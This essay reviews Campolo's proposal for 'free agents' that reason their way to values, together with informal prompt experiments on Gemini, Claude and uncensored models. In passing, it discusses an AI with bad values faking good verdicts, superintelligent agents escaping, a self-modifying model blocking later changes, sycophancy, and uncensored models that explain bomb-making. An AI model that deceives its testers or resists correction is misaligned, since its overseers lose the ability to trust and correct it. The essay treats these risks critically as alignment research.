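He then asks the reader to imagine that you will soon suffer badly unless you press a button. You would presumably press it because of reasoning, since the suffering has not started. He next supposes that a stranger will suffer instead, and that you will feel neither guilt nor sympathy whatever you do. Campolo hopes that you would press the button again, for much the same reason. He infers that extreme suffering seems important to a rational agent no matter who undergoes it.

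Campolo admits that this proves nothing. A selfish agent could know exactly how the stranger's pain will feel and still press the button only to spare itself. Human readers also find it hard to set sympathy aside, as he asks, because sympathy helped form their judgements about strangers.

An agent might instead conclude that nothing matters. Campolo answers with a wager. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that nothing matters and gives a 1% chance to the view that preventing the stranger's suffering is worth 100 (the numbers are invented). If nothing matters, pressing the button and leaving it alone are both worth 0. The expected value of pressing is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, against 0 for doing nothing, so the agent has reason to press however unlikely the moral view is. This works only if no opposing view offsets the moral one. If the agent also gave a 1% chance to a view on which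 preventing the suffering was worth −100, the expected value of pressing would be 0.

Campolo uses a similar argument against the possibility that agents with different biases would never agree. An agent that understood its biases and could change them would need a reason to keep them. If it had one, values would be comparable. Otherwise, the mere chance that the moral view is correct would favour biases that fit it.

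A reader replied by describing a stamp collector, a machine with a perfect model of reality that works out how many stamps each possible output would produce and picks the one that produces the most. It knows every moral fact, including that stamps are not very important, and it knows how to modify itself. The reader thought Campolo had assumed that the machine would choose its biases by asking what is moral, when it would actually choose them by counting stamps. Campolo replied that such a machine seemed possible but that his argument was not about it, because its knowledge does not affect its behaviour in the way a conscious agent's does. He argued that a conscious collector with enough knowledge would eventually ask whether stamps were worth collecting, and would end up acting morally.

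This reply depends mostly on the definition of a conscious agent. If a conscious agent is one whose conclusions about what matters can redirect everything it does, the definition excludes the stamp collector. It also excludes any creature that feels pain vividly but uses reasoning only to pursue a fixed goal, and such a creature may be possible. Campolo says that if the argument fails, he has most likely drawn the line between conscious agents and everything else in the wrong place.

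He also concedes that some agents might never care about others however much they learn, and that knowledge might never lead to moral behaviour without an incentive such as empathy. He falls back on the claim that at least some agents, including some people, do good because they think it matters, and that engineers could build a machine that does the same. This weaker claim is far more plausible, and it is enough for the free-agent project. But designers would then have to find out which properties make an agent behave this way, and Campolo has only rough intuitions about them.

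### Visiting every perspective

In April 2026 Campolo argued for a similar conclusion more directly. He imagines a device that lets a conscious being temporarily have someone else's experiences. After using it, a being that had never felt pleasure or pain would agree that some experiences feel better than others. He asks what an agent would do if it could experience every perspective this way.

Campolo thinks the agent would find two views hard to dismiss: that it is important to reduce suffering and improve wellbeing, and that nothing is important. The wager then favours reducing suffering. This time Campolo considers views that could change the wager's result. He finds nothing to support the view that more suffering is better for everyone, whereas the view that reducing suffering is important rests on the fact that feeling good feels better than feeling bad.

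Egoism is a more serious rival, because an agent directly experiences only its own pleasure and pain. Campolo notes that an egoist already makes sacrifices for a future self who is somewhat distant from the present one, so doing things for others cannot seem completely alien. He guesses that concern for everyone would seem stronger than egoism to an agent with the device. An egoist can reply that they will feel their future self's pain but not a stranger's. The device also biases the comparison toward concern for everyone, because someone who has lived through a stranger's pain has in a sense made it their own, unlike an AI that has only read about pain.

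Campolo nevertheless extends the prediction to unconscious AI, which could build a conscious and trustworthy AI and ask it what pain is like. The unconscious AI would then learn that pain feels bad, but the button argument relied on agents that had felt pain themselves.

The prediction requires that the agent's reasoning about what to do is unrestricted and has some influence on its actions. A weak influence may be enough, because an agent that can modify itself could use an occasional "spark" of moral motivation to make itself act on its conclusions more often. Campolo asks critics to predict what such agents would do, since experiments should eventually settle the question. This is a fair challenge, but experimenters would need to define "unrestricted" before they saw the results. Otherwise, if an agent reasoned its way to selfishness, someone could always blame a hidden restriction.

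### Do starting values settle the outcome?

One reader of *Free agents* thought that Campolo cared too little about the initial evaluation. The reader held that intelligent agents' values can be arbitrary even though human values are not, because any two humans have a lot in common that an AI need not share. The reader doubted that a society made up entirely of high-functioning sociopaths would make moral progress. The reader also recalled stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others, in which the sociopaths came to understand other people's values better and used that understanding to manipulate people.

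Campolo replied that the more convergence he saw in experiments, the less the initial evaluation would interest him. For now he considers that evaluation a useful tool. For example, a designer could start from the moral scores that language models can already give to sentences.

In 2025 Campolo directly addressed the case of antisocial people, citing Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that scientific data do not support the belief that psychopaths are untreatable. He also asked whether the most immoral person imaginable would stay the same after a week of the worst experiences humans have ever had. Perhaps that person would change, but they might become someone who would do anything to avoid another such week, whatever the harm to other people. A psychopath who behaves better after therapy may have learnt only that cruelty is bad for the person who commits it.

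A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that free agents would be an easy way to misalign AI. They thought human reasoning about goals always stems from instinctive desires for things such as food, relationships and freedom from physical harm. These desires are hard to put into a machine, and if the designer made a mistake, the agent would build its morality on that mistake. Teaching it existing ethics might help, but an agent without those instincts could still draw conclusions from our principles that we would reject.

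Campolo's counterexample was concern for wild animals. Some people worry about the suffering of snakes and insects, even though these animals provoke an instinctive aversion. He asked whether, if empathy explains this, a person who lost their empathy would stop caring about everyone. He thinks caring would become harder but would not stop, because it also depends on the ability to reason and generalise.

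The example shows that reasoning can overrule one instinct, but not that it can work without any. People who worry about insects usually start from the thought that pain is bad and apply it more widely. An agent that started by valuing control over its surroundings could generalise just as skilfully and end up wanting control over everything. For Campolo to be right, an agent must be able to discover that suffering is bad whatever values it starts with. His argument from knowledge is meant to show this, but it doesn't show that the selfish agent is mistaken.

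### Does moral progress show that reasoning improves values?

Campolo argues that history, which he describes as far from a random walk, supports convergence. He relies on the philosopher Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016). Huemer uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He argues that human values have become more liberal over time and that the best explanation is moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad as a matter of fact. He thinks values have changed in this way because people are gradually finding out what is right.

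A reader objected that people who look back will always see progress towards the values they now hold. A society that had grown more oppressive would celebrate its deeper loyalty to family, race or country rather than call the change a rise in oppression. Campolo thought that many ethicists in such a society would disagree, and that people cannot describe just any trend as moral progress. Rising steel production, for instance, would be hard to describe that way. The reader also mentioned changes that fit badly with a story of moral progress: acceptance of homosexuality was high in ancient Rome, then fell, then rose again, and the treatment of farm animals is now worse than ever.

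Cultures also copy one another. The reader suggested that history might supply as little as one independent observation, since attitudes to homosexuality in Japan and the United States, for example, did not change separately. Liberal values might help economies grow, and other societies might then imitate the rich ones. Another commenter remarked that the world has also converged on Coca-Cola and jeans, and brought up the legend that some seventy scholars, working in isolation, produced identical Greek translations of the Hebrew scriptures, known as the Septuagint. Their agreement is impressive because they worked in isolation. Campolo answered that it would be hard to find strong objections to so many alternative explanations, and that he was unlikely to convince anyone Huemer had not already convinced.

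The hindsight objection is less damaging than the copying objection, because Huemer's standard is definite enough that people who don't share it can still apply it. But even a real trend among connected human societies is weak evidence about an artificial agent. Campolo could drop the appeal to history without losing much, since free agents would allow a better test. Researchers could train several of them separately, with different starting values, and see whether they came to agree.

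### What counts as evidence about value?

The results of such a test would be hard to interpret without some idea of what counts as evidence. A reader asked which influences on a free agent's values Campolo regards as evidence and which as sources of error. The agent should learn a great deal from the culture around it if moral truths depend on culture, but cultural differences can only lead it astray if they don't. The reader doubted that an agent could settle whether moral truths depend on culture unless it was superhuman, given how little progress human philosophers have made on the question in a few thousand years.

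The reader was an anti-realist, meaning they denied that there are moral facts of the kind Huemer defends. They compared designing an ethical system to designing software for a society. Value learning researchers, for instance, want an AI to find out what people value and act on it. Moral claims then become claims about people, which the AI can investigate with polls, surveys and focus groups.

Campolo replied that some basic moral statements might be true in every culture, for example that reducing everyone's pain is better than maximising it, while others might depend on culture. He would like the agent to be more objective than a human philosopher. But he admits that the only practical way to build it may be to use language models, which learn from what humans write.

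His 2025 argument gives a more definite answer, that pleasure and pain are themselves evidence about value. An agent that accepted this could condemn torture even where most people approved of it. The evidence would help less with harder questions, such as how to weigh one person's agony against small benefits to thousands of others. Two agents could both accept that suffering is bad and still disagree about such trade-offs. If they used human opinion to settle the disagreement, they would inherit any blind spots people have.

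### Comparing several agents

The same reader thought it could be extremely dangerous to build several free agents much smarter than humans and compare them. If they escaped and disagreed about morality, they might go to war and then impose their opinions on any surviving humans. The reader added that humanity has already run this experiment on itself. Ideas such as the Golden Rule come up often, but moral views vary a lot, and people frequently fight over minor differences.

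Campolo thinks people in AI safety circles call too many experiments extremely dangerous. His approach does not require superintelligence, and he has suggested experiments that researchers could run on existing models. He denies that experiments on smarter-than-human AI lead to catastrophe by default, because researchers could restrict the AI to answering yes or no. He also complains that people who raise this objection assume experimenters will do their job in basically the worst way possible.

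Restricting the agent's outputs is reasonable for early experiments, since a weak language model that changes its mind about euthanasia can do little harm. With a very capable agent, the restriction would limit what researchers could learn as well as what the agent could do. An agent that can only say yes or no cannot explain its reasons, and Campolo wants a machine that can convincingly explain why witch hunts are wrong. Researchers would have to infer the agent's values from its verdicts. An agent with bad values could give the verdicts they hoped for, so good answers would not show how it would behave with more freedom.

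The reader also asked how Campolo would decide which agents to put into widespread use if they disagreed. He replied that no one person should decide. He would already be pleased if a few ethicists or AI researchers considered a free agent's moral beliefs, and he found it hard to predict what would happen next.

That leaves open how a group should choose among agents. If its members pick the agent whose conclusions they like best, current opinion becomes the standard again. They could instead trust the conclusions that agents with very different starting values reached separately. But this would help only where the agents agreed, and the reader was asking about cases where they disagree.

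## What the tests on language models show

In *Free agents*, Campolo proposed an experiment that researchers can run on an ordinary language model to start testing these ideas before a free agent has been built. The experimenter asks the model to give some sentences moral scores, tries to get it to reason about morality, and then asks for the scores again. To start the reasoning, the experimenter tells the model what it is, points out that it could have answered differently, and asks it what matters.

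Suppose a model rates "It is fine to boil a lobster alive" 6 out of 10 before the conversation and 2 after it. The model may have reasoned its way to the lower score or guessed what the experimenter wanted to hear, or its scores may vary that much between runs. Campolo said that the experimenter would have to find the main cause of the change, which might have nothing to do with independent thinking. One way would be to hold a second conversation that defends boiling lobsters with bad arguments. If that conversation raised the score as much as the first one lowered it, the model was probably following the user.

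In 2023 Campolo doubted that most models could take this test, because they lost track of earlier information after a few prompts and heavy fine-tuning had made them friendly but less able to do anything else. Both problems had eased by late 2025. Developers were training models to reason before answering, the models could follow page-long prompts, and anyone could download versions with fewer restrictions. Campolo then asked models what matters but did not score anything before and after, so his later results lack the comparison that made the 2023 design useful.

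### Asking models what matters

Campolo published the results on 27 April 2026 as *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*. Between August and December 2025, he tested five models: Perplexity Deep Research (which searches the web), Grok 4 Expert, Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think and Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. He added a sixth, Gemini 3.1 Uncensored, in April 2026. He puts the total at about 20 to 30 prompt-and-answer pairs, or an average of roughly four to six for each of the original five models. He doesn't give a count for each model or say how many answers went each way.

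A typical prompt asks the model to play a very intelligent, rational and unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles, questions its own assumptions and ignores what others say unless they are correct. It then asks whether some things matter more than others and are worth doing something about. Campolo reports five findings:

1. Given prompts of this kind, the models tend to answer that some things do matter.
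2. They all tend to base this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They do so even when Campolo has them argue for nihilism or moral relativism, argue for the opposite view, and choose between the two. The order of the arguments does not seem to be the main cause of the choice.
3. They may give similar answers to prompts that do not seem to call for reasoning, such as one that only asks the model to take the perspective of an observer of the universe.
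4. They tend to give nihilistic or existentialist answers to the bare question "Does anything matter?"
5. They argue for nihilism at length if asked to.

When Campolo asked about the foundations of ethics and offered a choice of theories, the models preferred consequentialism to deontology (the view that morality consists of duties), virtue ethics and nihilism. The few times he asked for the opinion of the average philosopher, the answers gave a little more space to virtue and justice.

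Campolo rightly calls the findings preliminary. Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and a few conversations with each model can't show how often this happens. Their developers also trained them on much of the same text, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their answers independently.

### Advice from Gemini

In the most elaborate example, Campolo asked Gemini 3 to write a prompt that would get a language model to reason about morality without bias. He explained that he would use the conclusions to steer the model's later answers. Gemini wrote a prompt with instructions to adopt a "View from Nowhere", to doubt intuition, culture and biological drives, and to take seriously the theory that all moral claims are false. Campolo pasted the prompt into a new conversation.

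Gemini answered that nothing has value in a universe without feeling, but that pain is by its nature something to avoid. It argued against nihilism with a wager much like Campolo's. If nothing matters, maximising flourishing, maximising suffering and doing nothing are all worth 0. If experiences matter, they are worth +∞, −∞ and 0 respectively. So maximising flourishing never does worse than the alternatives and may do infinitely better. Gemini concluded that an agent should optimise "the Total Integral of Conscious Valence", roughly the sum of good and bad feeling over time, and give priority to preventing the worst suffering.

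Campolo finds the wager very interesting, but Pascal's wager was listed in the prompt as an acceptable way to reason, and the infinite values make the result fragile. If the agent gives even a tiny probability to a view on which flourishing is infinitely bad, its calculation has no definite answer because it contains both +∞ and −∞. Gemini had also brought up suffering before the main reasoning started. While drafting the prompt, it wrote of "the necessity of addressing suffering" and offered the minimisation of suffering as a sample conclusion. Campolo thinks this happened because either something had already biased the model or it had already worked out where impartial reasoning would lead.

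He then told Gemini to adopt its principle and asked what an individual should do. Gemini recommended a plant-based diet, donations to effective charities, and careers in fields such as AI safety, pandemic prevention and mental health. For humanity, it suggested a United Nations office for existential risk, a halt to the expansion of factory farming, and a measure of wellbeing to replace GDP.

Campolo is impressed that Gemini gave him such altruistic advice though he had never said that he wanted to do good or reduce suffering. He grants that by this stage Gemini was drawing on effective altruism and no longer reasoning from first principles. Its visible reasoning suggests that some of the advice also came from values it had before it adopted the principle. Before it gave its advice for humanity, Gemini noted that its safety guidelines still applied, called the request flawed, and shifted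 its focus to extreme suffering and existential risk because this felt "more ethical". Campolo recalls trying the whole sequence only once.

### The independent alignment procedure

Later in 2026 Campolo turned this kind of exchange into a procedure for making a moral adviser, a chatbot that gives ethical answers for its own reasons. Developers would start with a model that has only learnt to continue text, either an existing one or a new one trained on data without ethical philosophy or politics. Campolo doesn't know which would work better and thinks researchers should try both.

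The developers would next train the model to solve problems by reasoning, without training it to be a nice and helpful assistant. The problems would range from common sense to difficult science, and some would require guesswork. None would be ethical dilemmas, because Campolo wants the model to apply general reasoning to ethics rather than imitate approved solutions.

In the next and central step, the developers ask the model for the strongest case that some things matter and the strongest case that good and bad are a human invention. The model compares the two and decides how to act. It then reflects on its reasoning and proposes a change to itself that would make it act on its conclusion. Campolo includes this reflection because the reasoning may have been faulty, or the model may need to think more before it changes anything.

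People read the proposal and carry it out "if the modification seems thoughtful and sensible". The change could be a new set of instructions or a new training procedure. The developers repeat the process until further changes make little difference to the model's behaviour. The earlier loss-function example works the same way, but with a narrower choice of changes.

The first step may be hard to carry out. Developers could remove philosophy books and party manifestos, but novels, court reports and family advice columns are full of moral judgements too. A model trained on none of these would have very little information about people. The stopping rule is also weak, because a model whose first proposal was to block all later changes would meet it almost at once, whatever its values were. Human approval protects against a harmful proposal, but people with a serious moral blind spot may also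 reject a good one, as many learned men of 1500 would have done.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let existing models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people from harm more diligently. They also put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made them. This is encouraging for anyone who feared that models would use the chance to remove their moral limits. But a model trained to value honesty will probably ask for more honesty, so the result is weak evidence of what a model that starts with almost no values would do.

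### The Claude trial

Campolo tried the central step on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. He did not train his own model, and Anthropic had already trained Claude to have moral values, so the trial can't show that a nearly amoral model would reach the same conclusions. He asked Claude to act as an unbiased observer of the universe, build both cases, and write a text that users could paste in front of their requests to make a model act on the conclusion.

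In favour of value, Claude argued that pain is bad because of how it feels. It imagined a being that suffers intensely but whose brain has been rewired so that it sincerely says it doesn't mind. Something still seemed wrong with the being's condition, so Claude concluded that the badness of pain apparently doesn't consist in a preference against it. Claude added that every agent treats some outcomes as better than others, and that even someone who argues for nihilism cares about getting the answer right.

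On the other side, Claude argued that evolution would have given us the belief that pain is bad whether or not it was true, because creatures that avoided injury had more offspring. Facts that motivate everyone who recognises them would also be unlike anything else we know of. And shared ancestry, empathy and social change can explain our moral beliefs without any moral facts.

Claude settled on a position it called "perspectival moral realism". On this view, nothing has value apart from minds, but once conscious beings exist, there are facts about what is good or bad for them. Claude thought the argument from evolution showed that our moral intuitions are unreliable, but not that they are all false. It also argued on practical grounds that if suffering matters and we ignore it, we do real harm, whereas if nothing matters, we lose little by trying to prevent suffering.

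Claude then admitted a gap in its case, which is that the fact that suffering is bad for the sufferer does not automatically give anyone else a reason to prevent it. This is where the selfish agent in Campolo's button example escapes his argument. Claude called the gap enormously important for practical ethics and left it open.

Claude's instructions tell the model to treat the badness of suffering as near certain, to hold particular moral conclusions more loosely, to be honest even when that is uncomfortable, and to decline harmful requests once, without moralising. They don't mention that Claude had to assume some concern for others to get from its conclusion that suffering is bad to these instructions. A selfish agent could agree that a stranger's suffering is bad for the stranger and still see no reason to decline a harmful request.

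Campolo is most interested in the instructions' call for continued reasoning. Gemini's principle was fixed and could fail in unusual cases, while Claude's text was meant to pass on "a process, not a set of conclusions". Claude's text is better in this respect because it allows a model that follows it to find mistakes in it. But when Campolo asked whether there were better options, Claude's reply was that text in a prompt affects a model only slightly, and that a model prompted to reason from first principles may only be imitating such reasoning.

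### Why the models answer as they do

Campolo thinks the models most likely answer as they do because they reason about how the world works. They can infer from their training data that some animals are conscious, that severe pain is worse for a conscious being than health and happiness, and that a world of healthy, happy beings is better than one where the same beings are in agony. He would find it strange if models came to understand almost everything except ethics. He thinks the next most likely explanation is that they give the average ethicist's perspective, with some bias from the prompts.

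Campolo first considers whether companies have simply trained their models to say nice things, but the models give bleak answers to the bare question and readily argue for nihilism. Dolphin Mistral, which will explain how to build a bomb, gave much the same answers about what matters as the other models. So did Gemini 3.1 Uncensored, although it refused to explain bomb-making, and an uncensored version of Claude Opus 4.7 later responded similarly to the Claude prompt. This is good evidence that the answers do not depend on a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about other effects of training, since a model can lose that tendency and still have learnt how a thoughtful answer about suffering sounds. Campolo accepts that completely ruling out training as the explanation would require tests on models that have had no such training.

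Human ethical writing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the models' answers. Campolo replies that if models merely averaged the philosophy in their training data, the works of Aristotle and Kant should have led them to emphasise virtue and duty. Utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering the highest importance, became a distinct position only in the eighteenth century. He adds that if models repeated whatever people most often write about what matters, the longer prompts should have produced the same existentialist answers as the short one.

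These replies would work if a model drew equally on everything it had read, but a prompt changes which writing is relevant. People who ask online whether anything matters are often in an existential mood, and people who announce that they will reason about ethics from first principles often end up discussing suffering. A model that had learnt both associations would produce the pattern Campolo found. He considers a similar explanation, that his prompts make models answer like members of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He replies that those communities disagree a great deal, and that the shorter prompts get similar answers. The disagreement matters little here, because few people in either community deny that suffering is bad. His point about the shorter prompts is stronger, although asking for the view of an observer of the universe also suggests a certain kind of impartial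 writing.

The longer prompts may also steer the models by telling them to set aside tradition, majority opinion and, in Gemini's version, gut feeling. This instruction is not neutral between moral theories, because it excludes most of what people usually offer in support of loyalty, honour and religious duty, but not the unpleasantness of pain. Campolo asks critics whether he should have told the models to be irrational or to ignore evidence. He should not have, but someone who thinks that tradition contains moral knowledge would say that the prompts did tell the models to ignore evidence.

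A model may also just be agreeing with the user. Campolo says he wouldn't be shocked if a model went back and forth between realism and anti-realism depending on the wording. In the Claude trial, he suggested that changing Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, might work better than a pasted text. Claude agreed that it very likely would. The suggestion was reasonable, so Claude's reply doesn't show flattery, but sincere agreement and flattery are hard to tell apart in a friendly conversation.

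Campolo challenges anti-realists to identify the mistake Claude made and explain why it made it, given that such models make progress on hard problems in mathematics and science. He also asks them to replace the sceptical case in his prompt with their own best argument and see whether a leading model changes its conclusion about how to act. If they suspect that safety training makes the model too nice, they can use an uncensored one. He doesn't rule out that they could succeed, but he expects smarter models to be more likely to call suffering bad.

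An anti-realist has a fairly good answer to the first part. Claude conceded that there are probably no moral facts independent of minds, and wrote that much of the dispute is about terminology. An anti-realist can accept that pain is bad for whoever feels it and point to the gap that Claude admitted. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it seems. Developers can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right, but they have no such check for a conclusion about what matters, so a model that is good at mathematics may not be good at working out what matters. As for the second part, a model that changed its mind might have met a better argument or might only have been agreeable, and the challenge can't show which.

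A model may also be reasoning while still being influenced by people. A philosophy student reasons, but from premises she mostly got from others. For Campolo's purposes, the important question is whether a model can reach a sound moral conclusion that its sources do not already contain. He accepts that if the models only combine existing ethics, these prompts can't reveal what people will come to value decades from now. One test would be to train a model without ethical philosophy, as he proposes. Another would be to train a model only on texts from before some moral change, such as the abolition of slavery, and see whether it condemned the practice more firmly than its sources did. There may be too few old texts to train a capable model, and some of their authors were already critics, but the test would closely resemble his puzzle about witch hunts.

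### From judgement to action

Even a model that reasons well about ethics might not act on its conclusions. That would be a serious problem for Campolo's procedure, whose central step is asking a model questions. A model could explain very well why suffering matters and still behave quite differently when working on a task.

Training can narrow this gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes three methods Anthropic uses on Claude: training on documents that fit Claude's constitution, on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and in varied simulated tasks where the model earns rewards. Anthropic measured the results with tests that tempt a model to misbehave in situations unlike those it trained on. All three methods made misbehaviour less common. Improving the example answers helped consistently, and so did adding simple variety, such as descriptions of software tools the model never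 had to use.

Anthropic chose the values in these experiments, so the experiments don't test whether a model can work out its own. They do suggest that thorough training can make values influence a model's conduct in new situations, which a pasted text is unlikely to achieve. Campolo's procedure allows such training, because a model may propose a new training procedure for itself. Developers could write documents and example answers based on the model's conclusions, then use Anthropic's methods to train it on them. The training would reinforce mistaken conclusions as effectively as sound ones, so the developers would need to judge the model's reasoning first.
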